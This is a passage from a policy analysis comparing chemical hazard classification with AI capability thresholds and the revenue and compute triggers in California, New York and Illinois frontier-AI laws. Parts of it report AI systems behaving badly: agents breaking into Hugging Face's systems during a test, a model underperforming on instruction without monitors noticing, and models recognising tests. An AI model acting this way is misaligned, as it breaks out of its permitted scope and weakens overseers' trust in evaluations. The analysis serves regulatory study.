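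The cut-off is a convention, like the blast pressure EPA chose for explosives, since nothing in biology separates 0.5 from 0.6. But the law sets the number and standard methods specify how to do the test, so anyone who has the result can work out the category. Suppliers don't need a new animal test for every product, since they can use existing data or evidence from a closely related substance (read-across).

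### Levels defined in words

AI developers mostly define their capability levels in words. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which Fortune (2026) describes as an internal policy, has levels called High and Critical for fields such as cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Each company tests its model on sets of tasks, asks experts to try it on harder problems, and judges whether the overall results match a level's description.

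Some of the tests have numerical cut-offs, but OpenAI treats these as indications. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its most advanced released model, gives cut-offs for four tests related to the Critical level in biology.

| What the model has to predict | Indicative cut-off | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| Whether variants of a harmless virus's shell will package DNA | 0.600 | 0.528 |
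| How mutations change the function of a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Which animal cells some bat coronaviruses can enter | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations appear as a virus of bacteria evolves (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

OpenAI says it is difficult to set a threshold for the last three tests. It relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it expects to change the methods and thresholds as it learns more. The tasks are also only proxies for designing a dangerous pathogen. Toxicity tests also use a proxy, harm to animals, but regulators have far more experience of how that relates to harm in people.

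Anthropic moved further away from fixed cut-offs in the version of its policy adopted in February 2026, which puts less weight on ruling a capability in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, a set of notes on Anthropic's evaluation of an earlier model. Chemical law keeps the hazard class separate from the assessment of risk. An overall assessment may describe a model's danger better, but a legislature would find it harder to attach a duty to such an assessment.

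### Astra and the Critical level for cybersecurity

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important systems and build working attacks on them, all without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

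On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said Astra had reached it. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level.

Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into attacks, but OpenAI thinks exposure to old flaws in training may have inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and broke in through a different published flaw it recalled. OpenAI therefore built tasks from 20 serious flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra did much better on these tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and used two previously unknown flaws.

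The most direct evidence came from tests on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, but offered no ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had built an attack that escaped a browser's protective sandbox. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

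Irregular, an outside security company, got results that are harder to reconcile with the Critical rating. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of its attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target (one with all its defences in place), and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The results may differ because OpenAI's experts gave the model more time or chose easier targets. Even so, one browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" systems, so the rating is easier to defend as caution than as a literal reading of the definition.

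OpenAI made the determination itself. Its Safety Advisory Group then advised on whether the safeguards were sufficient for release, and its leadership decided that they were. While Astra's classification was in doubt, OpenAI paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements, encrypted the model's parameters and monitored all its tool use. It released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out the Critical level. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model's advanced cyber capabilities. Other defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also block legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

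### Opus 5.5 and two weapons thresholds

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to the notes in *CB Threat Models*, a model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, previously developed weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The second, CB-2, concerns new weapons.

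Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Its summary explains the CB-2 judgment mainly by comparison with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests and did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model. Anthropic says these weaknesses limit how well Opus 5.5 could replace scarce human experts.

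This is a form of read-across and can be no more reliable than the original classification. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier, made the same judgment with some uncertainty, which carries over to Opus 5.5.

Anthropic also judged its own model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), outside evaluators tested the model before release, among them Frontier Design and METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities. The system card's summary cites outside testing to support Anthropic's judgment about automating AI research, but mentions none for its judgment about chemical and biological weapons.

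Anthropic treats CB-1 as reached, so it released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it already used for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. Organisations whose research these safeguards hinder can apply to a verification programme for access, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026).

An earlier version of the CB-2 threshold concerned help to expert-backed teams with moderate resources. The revised version requires that a model be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record kept by a service that tracks companies' policies. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, and it may be one, but the new wording sounds more demanding. A model that could greatly help such a team without replacing its best scientist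 might meet only the old version. Unlike Anthropic, a chemical company cannot reword the hazard class its product is about to enter.

### Who tests, and whether the result repeats

Chemical manufacturers, like AI developers, classify most of their own products. But the EU fixes the classification of some substances itself, and new laboratory tests have to meet recognised quality standards. An authority that doubts a result can buy the same chemical from another supplier and send it to another laboratory. Only OpenAI sells Astra, and outsiders can test it without its safeguards only if OpenAI gives them access. Some governments have developed their own expertise. The British government's AI Security Institute has evaluated advanced systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic needs the institute to agree to a classification.

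Repeated tests of the same model can also give different results. On Irregular's set of ten long attack scenarios, Astra solved nine at least once, but its average success rate was only 59 percent. A tester who ran each scenario once would probably have recorded fewer than nine successes. Animal tests vary too, so two laboratories can put the same substance in neighbouring hazard categories. But a model's score often rises with more attempts, more time or better tools, whereas a liquid's measured flashpoint does not keep falling as a laboratory spends more on testing.

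### Testing a gram or testing the whole model

A chemist can measure how poisonous a substance is from a small sample, which has the same toxicity as a full tank but is far too little to poison a town. The company can therefore learn the hazard before it builds up a stock. AI testers cannot test a finished model this way. They can test smaller or earlier versions, but to find out what the final model can do, they have to run all of it, with whatever dangerous abilities it has.

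In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking ExploitGym, another test of turning software flaws into attacks. Fortune reports that the agents included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, since deactivated. OpenAI had rated Sol High, one level below Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) drew attention to the growing risks of developing and testing models internally. A legal duty that began only when a developer had finished its tests would have started after the break-in.

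A developer can reduce this danger by isolating the test, as OpenAI now does more strictly. But the developer has to isolate a model before knowing its level, so the containment cannot depend on the classification. Seveso III partly addresses a similar problem with its rule on substances that a runaway process could generate. A law on AI could likewise impose some duties once a developer can foresee a dangerous capability, before a test confirms it.

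### Classifying under doubt

Note 5 of Seveso III requires operators to classify waste and other unclassified material even when its danger is only likely. OpenAI's response on 7 August was even more cautious, since "cannot rule out" is a lower bar than "likely". A year earlier, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had also applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the level requiring them.

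Anthropic does not appear to have used the same standard for CB-2. It admitted some uncertainty about Mythos 5.1 but treated the threshold as not reached, possibly because it judged the chance that the model had reached it too small to act on. The choice of standard still matters, because a model with a one-in-ten chance of having a capability falls in the higher class if the company must rule that capability out, but in the lower class if the company only has to decide which is more likely. Note 5 applies one standard to every operator, while each AI developer chooses its own and can use different ones for different dangers.

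A developer unsure of a model's classification can also adjust the safeguards and leave the classification unchanged. Anthropic saw no indication that Opus 5.5 could develop new offensive cyber capabilities, but it chose a temporarily wider safety margin against attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards. A wider margin protects the public without requiring the developer to settle the classification, but it also blocks more legitimate work.

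### Low scores are weaker evidence than high ones

Breaking into a browser under properly controlled conditions shows that Astra can do it, but if Astra fails a biology test, it may lack the ability or the testers may not have brought it out. Evaluators call bringing out a model's abilities "elicitation", and a test with too little of it can underestimate the model.

One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge and an indicative cut-off of 80 percent. Astra scored 63 percent, but it refused to answer many of the questions. If OpenAI counts every refusal as a success, the score becomes 90 percent, so whether Astra exceeds the cut-off depends on how the testers treat refusals. OpenAI reports both figures. For its more advanced biology tests, it also used a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained without the usual refusals.

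Models can also pick up information about the test itself. In a protein-binding test that OpenAI has since retired, only one of the five candidates in each question worked. OpenAI did not tell the model how many worked, but some interim versions inferred this from a label in the computer environment that contained the phrase "single_true". A leak like this normally inflates a score, but a model that detects a test could also behave more safely, or less capably, than it would in real use.

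OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers told Astra to underperform deliberately, it could do so without the monitors catching it. OpenAI does not claim that Astra did this in the tests that determined its classification, but the ability means that a low score depends on an assumption about how hard the model tried. Anthropic has the same concern, and its *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges as a limitation of its assessment that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes an analysis which found that this earlier Anthropic model could often distinguish tests from real use, even when it did not say so.

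Thezvi also reports that testers did not draw out Opus 4.6's full capabilities in one evaluation. In a later article, *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi objects to Anthropic's explanation that Opus 5 was less dangerous in biology than Fable 5 partly because it wasted effort checking its own work and misjudged the scope of tasks. Thezvi argues that a skilled user might correct these habits, so what matters is what that user could get out of the model. The reasoning is sound, but someone would still have to show that users can correct them. The objection also applies to Opus 5.5, because Anthropic again relies on weaknesses in the model's performance to place it below CB-2.

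### Should the law use capability as a trigger?

Heim and Koessler would use compute only as a first filter and base the heavier duties on a measure such as a capability evaluation. Such a trigger would apply to a small model that is dangerous but not to a large one that is harmless. It would also remain valid as training methods improve, because a model that can break into a hardened browser is dangerous however little compute was used to train it.

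Critics object that a capability trigger comes too late. The Hugging Face break-in supports this objection, at least for duties that begin at release. A legislature could use planned compute to decide which developers must start testing, and require tests at set points during training. OpenAI already requires new Astra models to pass an alignment evaluation, a check on whether they behave as intended, before staff use them widely. Earlier tests would shorten the delay between a model gaining a capability and the duty starting, but would not eliminate it, because a model can gain a capability between tests.

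Another objection is that the law would reward weak testing. A developer that tests briefly and finds nothing would avoid the duties, while a more thorough competitor would have to comply. Even honest tests can fall short, as those at T2 Laboratories did. A legislature could specify minimum effort, including the number of attempts, the time allowed and the use of a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. It could also apply the duties until the developer proved that they were unnecessary. Both would help, but they would make testing more expensive, and models can quickly become too capable for specified tests to be useful. OpenAI has retired the tests it used for its High cyber level for this reason. Thezvi complains that Anthropic's tests of autonomy have the same problem, so the company has to rely on impressions.

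Capability tests can also miss dangers that nobody has thought of. Chemical classification has the same weakness, since a laboratory that tests only for toxicity will not discover that a substance explodes. This is a reason to keep a broader trigger alongside the capability trigger, but not a reason to ignore a dangerous capability once someone has found it.

The EU AI Act comes closest to a binding capability trigger, since its compute figure only creates a presumption of high-impact capabilities. But the Act sets no test score at which duties begin, and it compares models with the most advanced ones, which is closer to ranking them than to assigning a hazard class. California's frontier AI law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which gives their own capability thresholds some legal force, but compute and revenue determine which developers the law covers.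 New York's law does not take effect until January 2027. As of October 2026, no law in force in the EU or the United States appears to attach duties to a fixed, tested level of dangerous capability, and none seems due to do so by the end of the year.

### What would count as the quantity?

Seveso III applies only when a site holds a large enough quantity of a hazardous substance, so a laboratory with a gram of an H1 poison has no duties under it. A developer's capability threshold has no quantity test, so the precautions begin with the first copy of the model. This may be right for the most dangerous models, and Seveso III similarly sets its upper-tier threshold for dioxins at only one kilogram. For less dangerous models, a quantity threshold could distinguish a closely guarded research model from a service used by millions.

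One candidate is the number of copies running at once. It resembles an inventory, and a regulator could estimate the maximum from the developer's chips, much as some member states use a tank's capacity. But Astra's attack on the browser came from one task with up to 64 subagents, additional instances of the model that share the work. A threshold of a thousand copies would not have covered that attack, and lowering it to 64 would bring in almost any commercial service. Anyone who stole the parameters could also run copies that the developer's count would not include.

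The number of users is easier to measure, and the European Commission can already consider it when it designates a model. More users mean a greater chance that one of them intends harm. But the unreleased model in the Hugging Face incident had no public users, and a million users who can ask only for recipes are less of a danger than fifty who can use the model to attack computer networks.

Access may be the better measure because developers already vary it according to the danger. Anthropic offers one underlying model as both Fable 5.1, which is restricted in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5.1, which has fewer restrictions. According to Help Net Security, it also sends most cybersecurity tasks given to Opus 5.5 to an older model. Access can also change after a model is classified. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that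 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85 percent while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. The model's dangerous abilities did not change, but users could reach more of its biological knowledge, much as a site can take delivery of more of a chemical it already holds.

However, restrictions on access are also safeguards, and EPA refused to adjust its thresholds for safety devices. A regulator that counted only unrestricted accounts would be assuming that the restrictions worked. In OpenAI's tests of requests designed to get around its cyber rules, Astra itself refused 91.5 percent, which leaves 8.5 percent for the other safeguards to catch. A regulator could allow for this by counting restricted accounts at a discount:

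*A* = *U* + *p* × *R*

*U* is the number of unrestricted accounts, *R* is the number of restricted accounts, and *p* is the share of restricted accounts whose users could get around the safeguards. Suppose a developer has 50 unrestricted accounts and 10 million restricted ones. If one restricted user in 100,000 could get around the safeguards, *A* is 150. If one in 10,000 could, *A* is 1,050. The developer can read *U* and *R* from its records, but it can estimate *p* only by testing its safeguards. It would have the same incentive to stop testing early.

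## Firm size as a trigger, and the AI laws that add revenue to compute

Tonnage, training compute and tested capability describe a hazard, not the firm that owns it. AI laws in California, New York and Illinois also consider the firm's size. Each law's heaviest duties apply only to developers that have trained a very large model and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Legislators often use firm-size triggers in other fields. Supporters of these triggers usually argue that compliance has fixed costs, large firms cause more harm in total, regulators have few staff, and size is easy to check.

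### Fixed costs and total harm

Compliance costs that are the same for every firm weigh most on small ones, which was the concern behind the White House budget office's objection to OSHA's process safety rule. In *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, published in 1985, the economists William Brock and David Evans examined when regulators should give small firms lighter rules. A simplified version of the reasoning needs three quantities. *F* is the fixed yearly cost of compliance, *R* is the firm's revenue, and *b* is the harm that compliance prevents for each dollar of revenue. Covering a firm does more good than it costs if:

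*b* × *R* > *F*

Suppose compliance costs a firm $1 million a year and prevents harm worth 0.2 percent of its annual revenue. The cost equals the value of the harm prevented when revenue is $500 million. Covering firms with less revenue would cost more than it saved.

The formula assumes that harm grows with revenue. That is reasonable for faulty goods or a steady discharge of waste, because a firm that sells twice as much usually produces about twice as much of both, but it is wrong for a tank of chlorine. If a hazard study would prevent expected harm of $3 million a year at one tank, it is worth paying $1 million for the study whether the owner is a family firm or a multinational. The owner's revenue doesn't affect that comparison, so the regulator should cover either every such tank or none. OSHA accepted essentially this argument in 1992 when it refused to exempt small firms.

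AI can do harm of both kinds. The harm from bad medical advice and help with fraud grows with the number of users, and revenue is a rough guide to that number. Ball and Ramakrishnan give a stronger example by comparing a widely used AI system with a large bank. A malicious instruction hidden in a web page could make the system fail at many businesses at once, even if the model could not cause a catastrophe by itself. But the three state laws mainly address single catastrophes, which one customer might cause with one copy of a model.

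A small firm may be unable to afford the fixed cost of a study, even when the benefit to its neighbours would far exceed that cost. Exempting the firm saves it money but leaves the hazard unexamined. The government can instead help with the work, extend the deadline or reduce the fines. It can also conclude that a firm that cannot afford the precautions should not keep chlorine.

### Few inspectors and easy checks

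An agency with a handful of specialists cannot examine hundreds of developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier of AI, and they want the government to focus its limited attention on them. This is a good argument for a short list, but it does not show that firm size is the best way to choose it, because a high compute threshold also gives a short list, at least until training becomes cheaper. Staffing also depends partly on money. New York and Illinois charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws, so fees from a longer list could pay for more inspectors.

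A company's size is mostly easy to check. Companies keep accounts for lenders and tax authorities, and listed companies publish theirs. A private AI developer may not, so outsiders can be unsure of its revenue, but the state can demand the figure and an accountant can audit it. Training compute is harder to reconstruct. However, even an accurate revenue figure may be a poor measure of the danger.

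The law professor C. Steven Bradford argued in *Does Size Matter?* (2004), an economic analysis of small-business exemptions, that exemptions also have drawbacks. The regulator has to define size and enforce the definition, and some firms will change their behaviour to stay under the threshold.

### French firms with 49 employees

France is the best-known example of that last problem, because many of its labour laws begin to apply at 50 employees. From 1995 to 2007, firms that reached that size had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), by Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen, used data on French firms from those years and found an unusually large number of firms just below the threshold and a sharp drop at 50.

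They then modelled how large firms would have been without the rules, given how productive each one was. They estimated that the rules cost the firms they covered the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labour. They put the national loss at 3.4 percent of GDP if wages adjusted only partly, as they judged French wages to do, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely. Workers lost most and small firms gained. The GDP figures depend heavily on the model, but the bunching is visible in the data. Some of the bunching may exist only on paper, since a firm can report fewer employees than it has or use contractors.

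A French workshop that stops hiring at 49 employees to stay under a threshold of 50 produces less than it could, without making its machines any safer. A chemical site that gets below a quantity threshold often has less dangerous material that could escape, although part of the hazard may move to a lorry or a supplier's depot.

The French figures do not apply directly to AI. If crossing $500 million in revenue added $5 million a year in compliance costs, a developer that keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar it earns would need another $25 million in revenue to make up the loss. It would therefore do better to stay just under $500 million than to end up between $500 million and $525 million. But a company that doubles its revenue every year passes through that range in less than a month, so the states' threshold is unlikely to hold back many fast-growing developers. It also gives them no reason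 to build safer models.

### California, New York and Illinois

California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's unofficial copy of the law, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started training, such a model. It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is any person who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. The total includes revenue unrelated to AI.

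As first passed, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act defined a large developer by compute. The state later replaced that definition with California's revenue figure and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amended text, which the New York State Assembly (2026) printed in January, copies both of California's figures and its affiliate rule. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

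Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which uses the same two figures and also counts affiliates. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* reports that the governor signed it on 6 July 2026 and that it also takes effect on 1 January 2027, with many duties starting a year later.

| Duty | Who owes it | California | New York | Illinois |
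|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model | Every frontier developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Every frontier developer | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Make no false statements about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do not punish safety staff who report dangers | Every frontier developer | Yes | Not in this act | Yes |
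| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large ones only | Yes | Yes | From 2028 |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments | Large ones only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Large ones only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hire an independent auditor | Large ones only | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
| File an ownership statement and share the regulator's costs | Large ones only | No | Yes | Yes |
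| Maximum fine for a violation | Large ones only | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Regardless of the developer's revenue, all three laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

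The laws count compute separately for each model and include later training as well as the original run. A developer that trains a model with 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and improves it with another 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> has used 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> in total, which is over the threshold. A start-up that makes small changes to someone else's frontier model seems to fall outside the California and New York laws, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, the required amount of compute. Illinois's shorter definition is less explicit about this.

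New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state for their academic research on AI, whatever the size of their models. Like the American exemption for farmers' ammonia, this exemption depends on the owner's occupation, even though a dangerous model would be no safer in a university's data centre.

### What the revenue condition takes away

California's legislators said in their findings that they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The compute threshold already does that, because a company behind the frontier has trained nothing above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The revenue condition affects only small companies that have crossed the compute threshold, and the finding gives no reason to spare them.

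A later part of the act suggests that the revenue condition concerns ability to pay. It requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to keep the class of large frontier developers limited to those that are "well-resourced". The legislators also acknowledged that smaller companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that the state might then need another law.

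A small frontier developer has few duties in the meantime. For each new model, it must publish its website address, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions. It does not have to test whether the model could help someone build a weapon. It must report critical incidents, but all three acts fine only large developers for failing to do so. California and Illinois protect its employees if they report a danger. By contrast, even a lower-tier Seveso operator must have a policy for preventing major accidents.

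The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach". The law is also light on large developers, since a $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of a covered group's annual revenue. Such a light approach weakens the argument that a small company could not bear the same duties. Writing a safety framework takes skilled staff, but a company that has just trained a frontier model already employs people who know what the model can do. The yearly audit that Illinois requires is a more serious expense, and a legislature could reasonably give a small developer longer to arrange one.

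The revenue test also uses the previous year's revenue. A developer that earned $100 million last year might release a frontier model in February, earn $2 billion by December, and not become a large developer until January. A change of ownership can reclassify a developer sooner, whereas a Seveso site stays in its tier when it is sold. If a company with $10 billion in revenue buys control of a start-up that has trained a frontier model, the start-up becomes a large developer even though its staff and model are the same. If the company later sells it to independent investors, it may stop being one.

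A large company could also fund a developer without controlling it. Suppose it owns 30 percent of the developer's shares and supplies all of the developer's chips. If that does not amount to control, the company's revenue is not added to the developer's. The three acts define an affiliate by control, but their definitions do not specify how large a stake amounts to control.

### Federal law at the end of 2026

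Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by 2 December 2026 (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). The closest proposal began as a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) reported in June that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It covers only developers that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and it would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

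On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version of the bill. State laws that protect people more than the federal law would remain in force, and weaker ones would be preempted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). If the final bill attached its main duties to compute alone, small frontier developers could lose much of the relief they have under state law. If it copied the states' revenue condition, the resulting gap in coverage would extend nationwide.

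Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, write that it is still unclear what form any effort on AI would take. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for requiring frontier developers to have safety frameworks, though the president's party no longer controls Congress and the timing is uncertain.

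### Regulating the developer as a whole

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the trigger on a developer's spending instead of on any property of a model. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration, and they would also consider counting only spending on compute. They wrote the proposal before Ball joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

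One reason Ball and Ramakrishnan give is that some dangers do not belong to any particular model. A spy might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems that guard the company's models. A developer might also use a model privately to trade on financial markets, where the risk depends partly on the developer's other software and staff. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. For example, a developer could combine a highly capable agent that has no dangerous knowledge of biology with a weaker model that has the knowledge but could do little with it.

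They also expect frontier companies to change more slowly than the technology, so legislators would have to revise an entity trigger less often. A covered developer could report on its activities at regular intervals, and nobody would have to decide whether a modified model was a new one. They compare AI with banking, where a failure in a firm's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Drug regulators, by contrast, can approve one product at a time because a medicine does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

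These are strong reasons to make the duties cover the whole company, but weaker reasons to use its spending as the trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that a statute could mix company-based and model-based rules, for example by regulating all the risky activities of any developer that has trained one model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Similarly, under Seveso III, a quantity of chlorine triggers duties that cover how the operator manages the site.

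Spending is still a better trigger than revenue because it measures what the company puts into building AI, so a bank's income from mortgages would not count. A spending trigger would also cover a developer that has raised billions from investors and sold nothing. Because the sample statute includes planned spending, the duties could begin before the money has produced a model. Deciding which spending counts would be difficult, because the sample covers research with the express or foreseeable aim of matching or surpassing typical human abilities across many fields, and a developer could argue at length about its aims.

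A developer might also divide its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, using tests of common control in banking and similar tests in labour and bankruptcy law. They add that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few frontier firms. The affiliate rules in the state laws likewise group related companies when counting revenue.

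Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to the objection that a size trigger misses dangerous small developers. If models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, an entity rule limited to the biggest spenders would not be enough. They argue that the largest developers would still need special rules, and that society should strengthen its critical infrastructure against attack. Both may be true, but neither would impose any duty on small developers for their models.

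### The investors' case for revenue

In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argue that revenue should replace compute and training cost in laws meant to spare small companies. Both work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, so their firm stands to gain from the exemption they propose. That is a reason to check the argument carefully, but they also work closely with start-ups, and Appenzeller sits in on the start-ups' board meetings, so they know things about these companies that legislators may not know.

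Appenzeller and Perault's best argument is that training cost is hard to measure. If one developer spends $10 million adapting a model that cost another developer $40 million to train, it is unclear whether the result cost $10 million or $50 million. A start-up that builds on a free model often cannot find out what the original training cost. They also estimate that up to 90 percent of a model's true cost is spent before the final training run, on research, data and failed attempts. Revenue is easier to assign to one company, and a company with high revenue can afford to hire lawyers.

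In a later a16z conversation, *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, Appenzeller adds that any fixed compute threshold is a "time bomb" because chips keep getting faster. The leading AI chips had become about a thousand times faster in ten years, and he expects hobbyists to reach today's thresholds at home eventually. He is probably right that a law would then be hard to enforce. But a model does not become harmless because it has become cheap to train, so the difficulty of enforcement does not show that small developers are safe.

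He also describes start-ups with seven employees, most of them computer scientists, that spend much of their investors' money on computing power. In some cases, a few doctoral students raise more than $100 million. He argues for exempting these companies because they have no staff to write impact reports. But they are also the clearest evidence that revenue and headcount are poor measures of danger in AI. Like the firm with ten employees and 25 tonnes of chlorine, they can be small and still pose a large hazard.

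Appenzeller and Perault would answer that the law should regulate the use of AI rather than its development, and that revenue shows when a product has reached the market. That argument fits harms that customers cause, but not a model that escapes its developer's control during testing, like those that broke into Hugging Face, or one that a thief copies before release. A developer can also give a powerful model away, so that many people use it but it earns little revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that users usually cannot detect a tendency to deceive that a model acquired in training, so they can do little about it.

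The thresholds that Appenzeller and Perault discuss would cover very different sets of companies. They object to a Colorado proposal with a $5 million threshold because it would cover many start-ups. They mention two possible models, a Texas proposal with a $100 billion threshold and a federal competition bill with a $550 billion cutoff. A safety law that applied only above $550 billion in annual revenue would leave out almost every developer, because few companies in the world earn that much.

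Andreessen Horowitz considers even $500 million too low. In its summary of the conversation, the firm complains that one company with few employees reached a yearly revenue rate of $500 million after about 15 months, and that California would put it in the same class as Google. The firm overlooks both parts of California's test. The company would first have to train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the test counts a year's actual revenue rather than a yearly rate. If the company's sales rose steadily from nothing to a rate of $500 million a year over 15 months, it would have earned about $300 million in the last 12 months.

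Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after California's governor vetoed an earlier frontier AI bill, opposes using measures such as spending or the number of users to decide which models to test. Like Heim and Koessler, it says that a compute threshold can spare start-ups. It also argues that the other measures track a model's performance less well than compute does, and that regulators can measure many of them only after release. Revenue has the same timing problem, since a developer normally earns it once the model is on sale.

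Other critics think adding a revenue condition leaves the main fault uncorrected. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, sees no strong technical basis for the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which the Biden administration chose before any model on the market had reached it. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025. She wants Congress to have a federal centre write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and keep it up to date. She expects the states' laws to cover too many harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. The revenue condition exempts small developers whether or not their models are harmless, so the laws cover fewer harmless models but also miss more of the dangerous ones.

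### Three developers

Three invented companies show how much the choice of trigger matters. The first is a start-up with $20 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The second is a bank with $10 billion in revenue and a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The third is a developer with $10 billion in revenue and twenty models, each trained separately with 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The European row assumes that all three companies sell general-purpose models in the EU.

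| Trigger for the heavier duties | Start-up | Bank | Developer with twenty models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10<sup>26</sup> | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Compute above 10<sup>26</sup> and revenue above $500 million | Basic duties only | Not covered | Not covered |
| Revenue above $500 million | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
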